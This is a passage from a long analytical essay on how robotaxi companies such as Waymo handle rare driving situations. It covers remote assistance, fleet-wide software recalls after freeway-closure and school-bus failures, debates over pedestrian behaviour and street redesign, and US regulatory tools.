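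Motional says unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% in 2026, and credits better lane changes and other ways of avoiding obstacles. This is encouraging, but the share could also have fallen because other kinds of request grew. Waymo says its cars now request help less often per mile, but gives no figures.

Remote staff make mistakes, as they did in the school bus case and when a Coco operator steered a delivery robot through a bus shelter. Training should make such mistakes rarer. Waymo retrains its agents every six months, and an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, found that the programme followed the industry's recommended practice. The more serious weakness is that demand comes in peaks, which neither the training nor the audit addresses. A team large enough for the busiest hour of the year would have almost nothing to do in most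 other hours.

Companies can instead reduce the peaks in demand for remote help. Waymo's update for power cuts should prevent many unnecessary questions, but an earthquake or a wildfire would prompt different ones. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and reduces the number of available robotaxis when necessary. This works whatever the cause, provided the company acts before the cars already on the road get stuck. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that assume communications are down and remote assistants and retrieval crews are overwhelmed at the same time.

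The number of operators a company needs is the number of requests per minute multiplied by the minutes each request takes. With those two figures for an ordinary day, outsiders could estimate how large a surge the staff can absorb, but all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene.

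## Repairing a fleet after a failure

Remote assistance gets one car out of a situation, but the next car to arrive may need the same help. To stop a failure from recurring, a company has to repair the whole fleet. The process starts when somebody notices an incident, perhaps through the company's own monitoring, a traffic ticket or a passenger's video. Engineers search the fleet's logs for similar events to find out whether the incident was part of a pattern. If the risk looks serious, the company restricts where the cars may drive while the engineers look for the cause. They then change the software, test it and release it in stages, so that a bad update doesn't reach every car at once. Afterwards they watch for the failure to recur.

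A software recall makes part of this process official, but no car has to go to a garage. Waymo owns its whole fleet and installs the updates itself. By the time it filed its school bus recall in December 2025, all 3,067 affected cars had the new software.

After one car makes a mistake, an update can correct thousands of others, whereas a human driver who learns from a mistake improves only their own driving. But until the update arrives, every car has the same flaw. Suppose the flaw makes a car illegally pass one stopped school bus in 1,000, and each of 3,000 cars encounters a stopped bus once a week. The fleet will pass about three buses a week, or 24 in the eight weeks that a repair might take. With 30,000 cars, it would pass 240. The flaw shows up sooner in a larger fleet, but the fleet also fails more often each day while engineers look for the cause, so a growing company has to repair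 faster or restrict its cars earlier.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in late 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone, and five more such incidents occurred on 19 April, according to Waymo's first recall filing on the problem. The road authorities had planned these closures. On 20 April, the company's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the incidents. It restricted freeway driving until Waymo had made operational changes to improve how its cars detected and responded to closures.

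On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones beside a closed lane and into an active construction zone. Elliot Slade, who was probably in one of them, wrote in a post quoted by SFist (2026) that his car accelerated to highway speed among construction trucks and that police chased it. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day.

Twelve of these 13 incidents happened on two days, so they probably involved only a few closures, which several cars misread in the same way. A warning from the first car could have kept the others away, but a car can't warn others about a closure it hasn't recognised.

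Waymo decided on a recall on 8 June. It reported the defect on 12 June, according to NHTSA's letter of acknowledgement, although the first published form is dated 17 June. The recall covered the 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a human driver. Waymo's amended filing of 2 July describes the repair. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more priority over other freeway hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered one.

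The company began installing the update on 16 June and finished on 29 June. It says in the filing that freeway driving resumed from 25 June, but Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the return on 29 July. Talk 650 KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) describes a two-month pause, which also points to late July. Both dates may be right if the cars first drove without paying passengers, but Waymo doesn't say in the filing whether they did.

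### The freeway ban

Waymo recorded 11 more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November, according to its filing for a further recall, 26E086. Three happened after the company had introduced a new restriction.

The sources give different dates. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* reports that one car entered a construction zone on 5 November. Rzeczpospolita's *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy* gives the same date for three cars that entered a closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Waymo's filing dates the three-car incident to 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said the Burlingame incident happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions" (quoted in WOKV's *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling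 incidents*, 2026), which fits the later date better. Most likely there were two separate events, and the Polish newspaper combined them.

On 6 November, highway patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco while debris was cleared from the road. A Waymo drove past the stopped traffic and tried to get round the patrol cars. It stayed back only after several officers blocked it with their cars (Freedom Bunker, *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide*, 2026).

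On 11 November, the California DMV ordered Waymo's driverless cars off every freeway in the state, but the order became public only on 17 November. The department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets, although no regulator there had ordered it to. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California*.

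The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) calls this the second pause since Waymo launched its freeway service. The filings also record the April restriction and the one shortly before 9 November, so Waymo had limited its freeway driving at least three times before the ban.

On 19 November, Waymo filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles. Andrew Hawkins told KJZZ that the company had sent out an update to address the problems behind the ban. But according to The Straits Times, Waymo said it was still working on the remedy for closed lanes. Hawkins may have been thinking of the hand-signal recall, for which Waymo had finished the update. In late November, the freeway suspension was still in effect, and Waymo had not announced when it would end.

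Incidents happened at almost the same pace after the repair as before it, with 13 over 38 days in spring and 11 over 40 days in autumn. The repair may still have helped, because the fleet had grown and Waymo hasn't published how many closures its cars drove past correctly in either period. However, a repair that solved most of the problem should have made a more obvious difference.

### Stopped school buses

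The school bus problem began with a software update that Waymo released on 20 August 2025, which changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, and it had caused no known problems of this kind. After the update, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a stopped school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

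According to Waymo's recall filing, the company's monitoring found the first known case, on 22 September, about a week after most of the fleet had received the release. The car slowed to 5 mph and then passed the bus, but nobody issued a ticket. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. The Field Safety Committee approved a hotfix (an urgent update outside the normal schedule) on 30 October, and Waymo installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 tickets related to the defect but no collisions.

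NHTSA had opened its own investigation on 17 October because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). A video from Atlanta showed a Waymo pulling out of a side street, crossing in front of a stopped bus near children who were getting off, and turning left around the bus.

Waymo updated its last car eight weeks after the first known case, which is reasonably quick, but the violations continued. In November, the school district in Austin, Texas, sent a letter listing 19 of them. At least five came after Waymo told the district about a software fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. In one of the 19 cases, a student was still in the road. The district wrote that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required", according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled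 After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of the five may have involved cars still waiting for the hotfix, because the rollout lasted until mid-November.

A remote assistant gave a car wrong advice in Austin on 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the rollout ended, so incomplete installation can't explain this case. A Waymo with nobody on board was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and two extended stop arms. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) records that five other vehicles also passed the bus, one of them directly behind the Waymo.

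The November update stopped cars from prioritizing courtesy to a bus over the duty to wait. But in January the car had already stopped, and a human assistant gave it permission to go. To prevent a repeat, Waymo would have to improve the assistants' work or make its software reject an assistant's "No" when the car's cameras show a stop arm.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall had stopped the cars from running school bus stop signs. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes NHTSA's finding that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. Waymo replied that it had received no tickets over school buses since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

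NHTSA's finding that most of the incidents came after the remedy doesn't by itself show that the remedy failed, because the periods before and after it were very different in length. Suppose there were 40 incidents in the two months before the update was complete and 60 in the following year, which included nine school months. Then 60% of the incidents would have come after the repair, but the number per school month would have fallen from 20 to fewer than seven. The real numbers aren't public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that NHTSA marked the total as confidential.

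### Why a known problem comes back

By then, both problems had a name and had led to a recall and a repair, so neither was unforeseen. But a name like "closed lane" or "school bus" covers many different scenes, and a car can fail in each for a different reason.

| Scene | Known or likely reason for the failure |
|---|---|
| Ramp closure signs, Phoenix | The software did not recognise the signs |
| Cones beside an open lane, Bay Area | The car gave priority to avoiding other hazards, did not recognise the construction zone, or both |
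| Patrol cars holding back traffic, Interstate 280 | Waymo has not explained it |
| Waiting for a school bus, autumn 2025 | The car moved to get out of the bus's way |
| Waiting for a school bus, January 2026 | A remote assistant gave a wrong answer |

A patch can be too narrow to cover the next variant of a failure. The June update improved how cars respond to emergency vehicles, but according to Waymo's filing, only when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. If the filing is accurate, the improvement probably didn't apply on Interstate 280, where officers were holding traffic back for debris, even though the car needed to do much the same thing.

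A patch can also have side effects, as the school bus case showed. The August release changed predictions, and the problem appeared in a feature that engineers had designed for another purpose. Tests of that feature might have found nothing wrong, because moving out of a bus's way is usually courteous. A test with a stopped school bus would also have missed the defect if the test had ended as soon as the car stopped.

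Many of these failures come from a conflict between two sensible aims. In a simplified driving system with 20 aims that can conflict, there are 190 possible pairs, and changing the priority of one aim affects 19 of them. Engineers therefore can't safely test only the scene they wanted to repair. For example, the June update gave construction zones more weight relative to other freeway hazards. Too much weight could make a car brake sharply for cones with a truck close behind, though there is no evidence that this has happened.

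These two cases suggest that even the arithmetic in Koopman's heavy-tail argument, which was based on permanent repairs, was too optimistic. If a problem on the company's list has ten variants and each repair fixes only one, the company needs ten repairs to remove that problem from the list.

Restrictions are more reliable in this respect, since a car that stays off the freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane of any kind. After the flood in San Antonio, Waymo also restricted its cars while it worked on a full remedy. But a restriction needs a boundary that the company can enforce. It can exclude freeways on a map, whereas school buses stop on ordinary streets all over a city. In its school bus filing, Waymo mentions no restriction on where its cars could drive while it prepared the hotfix.

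### Whether the process works

Waymo presents its recalls and restrictions as signs that its process works. In June, it told Motor1 that it had found "an area of improvement", voluntarily restricted freeway driving and notified regulators before filing a voluntary recall (*Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*). Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, described the school bus recall as part of a commitment to continuous improvement. In reply to the November query, the company said it would welcome further discussion of recall procedures for software that changes over time, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*.

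Waymo found the first school bus case before anyone complained, and repaired the defect three weeks before it filed the recall. It also stopped driverless freeway trips in states that hadn't asked it to. A company that never searched its logs would probably file fewer recalls, so a low number isn't necessarily a good sign. The Los Angeles Times found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, even though its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew.

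But all this is much better evidence that Waymo responds to failures than that its repairs last. The company judged the June repair good enough for a return to freeways, but its cars were in closed lanes again by October. California imposed its ban only after Waymo's latest restriction on its cars had failed to keep three of them out of a construction zone. Hawkins sees a tension between Waymo's commercial need to expand and its still experimental technology. Freeways make longer trips practical, which gives Waymo a financial reason to return early, but nobody outside the company can tell how much this influenced the decision.

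To test whether a repair worked, outsiders need to know how often the cars encountered the situation and how often they failed. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (December 2025) requires Waymo to state how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which software version it was running in each incident and how the company learned about it. Investigators could use this information to calculate a failure rate for each version.

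For common situations, a large fleet can gather the evidence quickly. If the cars used to pass one stopped bus in 1,000, then by the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 encounters without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen, and 30,000 to show a tenfold improvement. If each of 3,000 cars encountered a stopped bus once a week, the fleet would reach 3,000 encounters in one week and 30,000 in ten. Waymo probably has enough encounters to determine whether its rate has fallen, and could publish the result.

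The absence of tickets since March is a weaker measure, because Waymo's first known violation didn't lead to a ticket and schools were closed for part of the period. A better count would come from a source other than Waymo, such as stop-arm cameras like those on the Austin bus in the January incident. Their records could show how often both Waymos and human drivers pass a stopped bus. Waymo's Safety Board looked at human violation rates before it decided on the recall, and the company says its update made its cars better than human drivers in this situation. Five other vehicles passed the bus in January, which makes the company's claim plausible but doesn't provide a rate.

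Closed lanes are harder to test than school buses because they are less common, and seven cars that pass the same cones correctly provide little more evidence than one. Investigators should count closures as well as cars, and record each closure's layout. While the suspension lasts, new evidence has to come from simulation, closed tracks and the freeway tests that Waymo is continuing with a specialist behind the wheel. Some of these tests should use closures that the engineers didn't study when they wrote the repair, preferably ones that someone outside the company has chosen. If the cars handled only the familiar layouts, Waymo would have fixed the recorded incidents without solving the underlying problem.

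## Asking people to adapt, and changing the streets

Software repairs don't reliably keep even familiar failures from coming back, so some people would rather reduce the number of odd situations cars encounter. Ng's appeal for lawful and considerate behaviour was one such proposal. Others call for signs on the cars, fences along the streets or live data about roadworks.

### Ng's argument

Ng defended his idea more fully in a 2018 article in the Los Angeles Times, arguing that people have always changed their habits when a new form of transport arrived. They learned not to stand on the tracks in front of a train, and drivers learned to take care around school buses because small children may dart into the road. There is also a technical argument for using crosswalks, since their painted lines and signals give the software clues that make it more likely to identify someone crossing there.

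Traffic already depends on this kind of cooperation. A car would have to stay below about 12 mph everywhere to be able to stop for someone who jumps out 5 metres ahead. Cars can go faster only because people rarely jump out in front of them.

Drivers need to be predictable too, which isn't the same as obeying the law. Rasouli and Tsotsos (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians*, describe a woman who was extremely hesitant at stop and yield signs. She had four accidents in four years, none of them legally her fault. In three of them another vehicle, in one case a police car, hit her from behind.

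Drive.ai, the start-up that Ng's wife co-founded, tried to make its vehicles easier to judge when it tested them in Frisco, Texas, in 2018. It painted them bright orange so that people would notice them and recognise them as self-driving, and fitted them with LED screens like those that show a bus's route number. A vehicle stopped at a crosswalk might display "Waiting for you to cross".

Some researchers wanted to teach the public as well. Maya Pindeus, whose company builds models of pedestrian behaviour, pointed to the awareness campaigns that Germany and Austria ran in the 1960s. Pedestrian deaths in Germany fell from more than 6,000 in 1970 to fewer than 500 in 2016. But cars, roads and emergency medicine also improved over that period, so the figures don't show how much the campaigns helped.

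### Brooks's objections

Brooks replied that self-driving cars were supposed to eliminate traffic deaths on the streets as they are, but under Ng's plan they would do so only after all pedestrians had learned to behave differently. If people could be taught to change their behavior, he argued, governments could do it today and save the 35,000 people who die on American roads each year, without any new cars. He pointed out that people still drive drunk even though it is illegal.

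The comparison with drunk driving is a little unfair, because a law that many people break can still save lives. Ng could reply that fewer surprises would still help. But he proposed asking people to behave instead of building AI for the odd cases, and Brooks is right on this point, because a fleet that encountered half as many jaywalkers would still encounter them every day, and its software would have to handle them just as well.

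Ng's examples also weaken his argument. Fences and gates keep many people off railway tracks, so good habits aren't the only protection. Around a school bus, drivers adapt so that children don't have to be predictable, whereas Ng was asking the people outside the vehicle to adapt. Several years later, Waymo's cars were still failing to do what human drivers are supposed to do around school buses.

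Another problem with asking pedestrians to obey traffic laws is that many already break them. *The Adaptability and Challenges of Autonomous Vehicles to Pedestrians in Urban China* (Wang, Li et al., 2020) cites a report that about 19% of pedestrians in Changsha ran red lights. In Lille, France, a third did. In a 2014 poll, only 13% of Americans said they had never jaywalked. Uber and Waymo seem to have accepted this, since both told the Los Angeles Times that they wanted to build cars that could handle the world without changing how people behave.

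### Blame and jaywalking laws

Brooks predicted that if a self-driving car killed somebody, people would blame the victim. Streetsblog's *Self-Driving Car Makers Prepare to Blame “Jaywalkers”* makes the same complaint and compares Ng's appeal with the origin of jaywalking laws. The historian Peter Norton told the Los Angeles Times that American carmakers lobbied hard for these laws in the early 1920s, largely to head off strict speed limits. Until then, most people thought streets were for everyone.

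Norton's history gives Ng a precedent, but it also shows that the laws moved responsibility from drivers, who operated the dangerous machines, to pedestrians.

More recently, California and New York City have loosened their jaywalking rules. Since 2023, police in California may not stop or fine someone for jaywalking unless a reasonably careful person would see an immediate danger of a collision. New York City legalised jaywalking in 2024, although people who cross outside a crosswalk must still give way to traffic. Asking people to be lawful therefore no longer rules out crossing in the middle of the block in either place. Even the old rules allowed more than Ng seemed to assume. Streetsblog points out that every intersection is legally a crosswalk, with or without paint.

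### Templeton's middle position

Brad Templeton, who has worked on automated vehicles at Google and Starship, thinks both sides are partly right. In *The dance between pedestrians and robocars*, he argues that the cars have an absolute duty not to put pedestrians at more risk than human drivers do, and should put them at less. A car should drive slowly enough to stop for anyone who steps out where people are expected to, mainly at crosswalks. In return, pedestrians shouldn't dart out from places where no car could see them, which most already avoid doing.

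He doesn't want cars to brake for everyone who stands at a corner, because many of them are on the phone or waiting for a friend. He also describes a case where a little more trust would help both sides. A pedestrian sees one car coming with a long gap behind it and walks towards the road, planning to cross just after the car has passed. The driver sees someone approaching, stops and waves. The pedestrian reluctantly crosses in front of the car, and by then other cars may have filled the gap.

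An automated car could learn to keep going here, but its prediction would have to be very reliable, because someone who plans to pass behind the car and someone who hasn't noticed it may look much the same until the last second.

In an earlier essay, Brooks describes how this negotiation works in his neighbourhood in Cambridge, Massachusetts. People there step partly into the road and expect the second car, not the first, to stop for them. In nearby Central Square, a steady stream of pedestrians can trap a car in a side street, but they often wave a patient driver through. These customs require drivers and pedestrians to adapt to each other, and they differ between neighbourhoods. Brooks worries that people will stop doing such favours for a car that can't respond.

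### A game of chicken

Another difficulty with Ng's proposal is that good automated cars give people less reason to be considerate. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to analyse encounters between pedestrians and automated vehicles. It models them as a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. At a crosswalk today, the pedestrian usually yields, even with the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or distracted and the pedestrian has far more to lose.

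A simple formula shows how this changes. Suppose crossing now instead of waiting gains the pedestrian $g$, and being hit costs $L$ in the same units. If $p$ is the pedestrian's estimate of the chance that the car will yield, crossing is worthwhile when the expected gain is greater than the expected loss:

$$pg > (1-p)L, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{L}{g+L}$$

With $g = 1$ and $L = 999$, the threshold is 99.9%. If one human driver in 500 would fail to stop, $p$ is 99.8% and the pedestrian should wait. If an automated car fails to stop once in 10,000 times, $p$ is 99.99% and the pedestrian should cross. A serious injury is much more than 999 times as bad as a short wait, so the real threshold is higher. But pedestrians can reduce the risk by taking one step into the road and watching whether the car slows down.

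In mixed traffic, whether pedestrians benefit from stepping out in front of a car depends on whether they can tell which cars are automated. If they can't, then with these numbers they would benefit from stepping out in front of a random car only if more than half the cars on the road were automated. If the automated cars are easy to recognize, for example because they are bright orange, pedestrians would benefit from stepping out in front of one even if it were the only one on the road.

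In UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, Millard-Ball says this would feel to a passenger "like driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children". He expects the cars to be slow in dense city centres, where some people may switch to walking and cycling. Each sudden stop also puts the passengers and the traffic behind at risk.

Templeton expects the same abuse. Because the cars record everything around them, he suggests that annoyed passengers could send the video to the authorities, who could use facial recognition to find people who repeatedly force cars to stop. This might well work. If ten seconds of a person's time are worth about 6 cents, a $50 fine for only one crossing in 900 cancels the gain. But if even such rare fines are enough, the system could easily drive people off the street altogether, a danger Templeton mentions.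 Streetsblog finds the idea disturbing.

### How people have behaved so far

Millard-Ball hadn't tested his theory on the street. He says in UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change* that he would like to walk out in front of an automated car but never notices one in time.

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, ran an experiment with a real autonomous vehicle that doesn't always yield. Each time it and a pedestrian are on course to meet, it chooses at random between full speed and half speed. It becomes more likely to slow down as they get closer, but the pedestrian can never be certain that it will. The researchers hope this will stop people from taking advantage of the vehicle. They think the threat needn't be a collision, because people also dislike having a vehicle pass very close to them.

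Twenty-seven people each crossed in front of the vehicle 20 times. The pedestrian went first in 57% of the recorded moments of conflict. The model fitted the participants' behaviour best when a collision was counted as only as bad as losing three seconds, although the researchers had programmed the vehicle with a figure of 100 seconds. In the formula above, a loss of three seconds and a gain of one would put the threshold at just 75%.

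For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, less than half a mile an hour, and a person on board could stop it at once. The participants had to take tiny steps. Their behaviour therefore doesn't show that people care so little about being hit by a car. The person on board stopped the vehicle three times, and each time the participant admitted to having tested the emergency stop on purpose and said they would have been less aggressive without it. Those three participants pushed ahead because they trusted the vehicle to stop, as Millard-Ball's model predicts.

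A car programmed to sometimes not yield at 25 mph would be hard to defend in court. It would also endanger people who don't know they are playing a game, such as small children.

In ordinary surroundings, people are often more polite. Wang, Worrall and Hespanhol (2024), in *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space*, studied video from 52 drives by a small electric car, mostly through pedestrian areas at the University of Sydney. Of the 304 reactions they recorded, 36% were people changing their path to make room, and another 13% were people standing nearby who moved aside. Once, people playing a ball game stopped and guided the car through. Another time, the car waited two and a half minutes behind a wheelchair user and two helpers who hadn't noticed it, until a passer-by intervened.

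However, a human was driving that car at walking pace, and the researchers counted only people who reacted to it. They also review studies with a hidden or absent driver, where the results are less consistent. Some people took photographs or tested the car, some kept away from it, and others deliberately blocked it or shouted abuse. Waymo reported that pranksters repeatedly stepped in front of its cars and away again. In a virtual-reality experiment, *Gentlemen on the Road* (2020), several participants grew more cautious because they couldn't see a driver, while others took more risks, such as crossing without looking.

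These studies give some support to both Ng and Millard-Ball. People do adapt to automated vehicles, but not all in the same direction. Much of the evidence comes from slow vehicles or from people who had never encountered an automated vehicle before, and people may behave differently once they are used to them.

### Signs on the outside of the car

Displays like Drive.ai's are meant to replace a human driver's eye contact and hand signals. Wang, Worrall and Hespanhol describe one design that thanks pedestrians and another that shows extra light signals to children and older people. Pedestrians in a European trial of driverless shuttles asked for something similar, and the researcher Shuchisnigdha Deb found that people also want warning sounds.

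That doesn't show that displays prevent collisions. Many field studies have found that pedestrians and drivers communicate mainly through movement, so a car that slows down early and clearly has already given the most useful signal. Templeton thinks people will soon get used to the idea that the car always sees them, and that an "I see you" sign will then look as silly as one on an elevator door.

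He may be too confident about that. Uber's radar detected Elaine Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash, but the software didn't recognize that she was crossing. A display based on the software's output would have given her no useful warning. Even a correct message applies only to the car displaying it. Someone who reads "Waiting for you to cross" might walk on into the next lane, where a human driver hasn't stopped.

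Distinctive colours help pranksters as much as careful pedestrians. According to Brooks, at least one manufacturer made its test cars look identical to ordinary ones so that other drivers wouldn't bully them.

### The Santa Monica crash

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo was driving away from an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, where it had just dropped off a passenger. The NTSB reports that five cars were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the fifth car and ran across the road between it and the car ahead, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The Waymo braked from 17 mph but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, got up and walked to the curb with minor injuries.

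When NHTSA opened its investigation, it described the vehicle that hid her as a double-parked SUV. The NTSB's account is probably more reliable because it relies on video from the school and the car. Police said she had crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Student Involved in Low-Speed Collision with Waymo Autonomous Vehicle Near Santa Monica*.

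In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), Waymo said its car had slowed to under 6 mph before hitting the child. According to its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If so, the car's faster reaction cut the energy of the impact by more than four-fifths.

But the model compares reactions "in this same situation", so it presumably gives the human driver the same starting speed. In its *ODI Resume* (2026), NHTSA instead asks whether the car showed "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with children and double-parked cars around. The car was well within the 25 mph limit where the crash happened, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier.

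A rough calculation suggests that those 2 mph mattered. The distance a car needs to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph gives 289 − 36 = 253, and stopping from 15 mph gives 225. A car that started at 15 mph and braked equally hard from the same point would have stopped just before it reached her. At drop-off time, driving slightly slower can therefore help as much as reacting faster. The calculation assumes steady braking and that Waymo's approximate speeds are accurate. It doesn't show that the car broke any rule, and many human drivers would have gone faster.

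The situation was foreseen, since Ng himself had mentioned children who dart into the road. Educating the public to be considerate works best on careful adults, who need it least. It does very little here, because a nine-year-old running to school isn't thinking about traffic. Rasouli and Tsotsos report that children and older people are worse at judging a vehicle's speed, and that younger pedestrians' behaviour varies more. Blind people can't see orange paint or read a screen, and drunk people may not care.

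Other people can adapt on a child's behalf. Parents can let children out at the curb, and schools can post more guards. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that school districts in Atlanta and Austin have asked Waymo not to offer rides during drop-off and pick-up hours. They asked because Waymo's cars had trouble with school buses, but the same restriction would have prevented the Santa Monica crash.

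### Changing the streets

A city can also change the road itself. Each measure removes different surprises and sends the bill to different people.

| Measure | Rare cases it reduces | Who pays | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fences or separate roads | People on foot in the road | The city, and pedestrians who must take detours | Someone climbs over, in front of faster traffic |
| Clearer lane markings | Faded or confusing lanes | The road authority, again and again | Roadworks leave old lines beside new ones |
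| Traffic lights that transmit their colour | Lights hidden by glare or a truck | The city | A power cut may stop the data as well as the lights |
| Electronic signals from traffic police | Misread or hidden gestures | Police forces and car companies | An officer has no device, or forgets to cancel a signal |
| Live data on roadworks | Closures the car doesn't recognise | Road crews, who must enter them | The data are missing, late or wrong |
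| Lower speeds | None in particular, but every surprise becomes easier to handle | Everyone in a vehicle, in lost time | Human drivers ignore the limit |

Arnold (2018), in *Driverless cars on collision course*, sees two possible futures for city streets. Cities could fence off the roads to keep pedestrians out of the way of automated cars, or give more space to walking and cycling. Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, offers planners much the same choice, and suggests that cars could drop people off at the edge of pedestrian districts.

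Fences would remove most pogo sticks from the road, but pedestrians would have to walk further every day. If the nearest crossing is 100 metres away, reaching the door opposite takes an extra 200 metres of walking, or about two and a half minutes. For 1,000 people a day, that adds up to about 40 hours. Some will climb over instead. Wang, Li and colleagues note that people in Chinese cities jaywalk even where a fence runs down the middle of the road. Someone climbing a fence would be rarer than an ordinary jaywalker, and cars would probably be going faster when they met one.

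Ng proposed gentler changes, including better lane paint, more reliable signals from traffic police and a system for logging roadworks. Templeton discusses them in *Rodney Brooks on Pedestrian Interaction, Andrew Ng on Infrastructure* and doubts that paint matters much, at least for cars with detailed maps. Google's car recognised its position from cracks and worn markings, and a smooth, freshly painted road slightly confused it. Electronic police signals look more useful. A "stop" signal that stayed in force until the officer cancelled it would have helped the Waymo that drove on in May 2026 after losing sight of an officer.

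Templeton mainly objects to relying on any of this. His "first law of robocars" is that developers should improve the car instead of asking the world to change, because cities change slowly and a car that needs special streets can't go anywhere else. One reader answered that very small improvements to the roads could save an enormous amount of AI research, and that road builders made much larger changes for ordinary cars between 1925 and 1975. The two views are compatible as long as the car can also drive safely on unimproved roads.

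Ng and Templeton both favor logging roadworks. Templeton suggests that crews use a phone app to report a closure before they put out the cones. Companies could also leave old phones in their road machines, and each phone would send a message whenever its machine stopped on a road for long. This would record even emergency repairs. The US Department of Transportation has since published a common format for such data.

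The data will sometimes be wrong. A phone's position can be off by several metres, more than the width of a lane, so the record may not show which lane is closed. Cars will take pointless detours if a crew forgets to report that it has finished, and may arrive at full speed if it forgets to report that it has started. A sensible rule would be for cars to avoid every listed closure but never to assume a road is open just because it isn't listed.

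Suppose crews log 98% of closures in time and a car working alone misses one closure in 100. If these failures are unrelated, the car will drive into one closure in 5,000. But if the company relies on the data and lets the car's own failure rate rise to one in 10, the car will drive into one in 500.

The failures are probably related, because closures made at short notice are less likely to be on the list and harder to recognise. Live data might have kept Waymo's cars out of the freeway closures that road authorities had planned for April 2026. The data would have been less likely to help in November, when highway patrol officers held back traffic on Interstate 280 at short notice to clear debris.

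Lower speeds help even in situations nobody foresaw. A car at 10 mph can stop in less than 4 metres, whether for a pogo stick, a running child or anything else. People near slow driverless shuttles in one European project said they felt safer than around ordinary traffic. But a mile takes six minutes at 10 mph instead of less than two and a half at 25, so cities will probably accept such speeds only on short stretches, such as shopping streets and the blocks around a school.

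## What regulators require of operators

Slower traffic and better records of roadworks wouldn't prevent every surprise, so someone has to decide what a company owes the public when its cars encounter one. A legislature can require every car to stop for a school bus, but it can't write a rule about a situation nobody has thought of. For human drivers, the law deals with this through general duties such as reasonable care, which courts apply after the event. Those duties are less useful to an official who must decide in advance whether to allow 3,000 cars that run the same driving software onto the road.

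Regulators have four main tools, and most use several at once.

| Tool | What it does about an unforeseen case | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and recalls | The company reports the first failure and repairs the whole fleet | Somebody has to suffer the first failure |
| Outcome standards | Harm from unforeseen cases counts towards the same total as other harm | The worst cases may not show up in the total for years |
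| Proof of a safety process | The company explains how it searches for hazards it hasn't listed | A thorough search can miss things, and a good description can flatter a poor search |
| Powers to restrict operation | The regulator can take cars off a road before anyone knows the cause | Regulators usually act only after a failure |

### Federal crash reports

The United States relies most on reports and recalls. Before 2021, NHTSA learned about crashes of automated vehicles haphazardly, from the press, the police or the companies themselves. In 2021, it ordered companies to report them. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems between June and December 2025, and another 787 involving driver-assistance systems that a human has to supervise. By July 2026, the agency's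 follow-up had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

In 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some kinds of crashes that had rarely led to follow-up, as well as monthly reports from companies with nothing to report. It is now drafting a regulation to make the reporting requirement more permanent.

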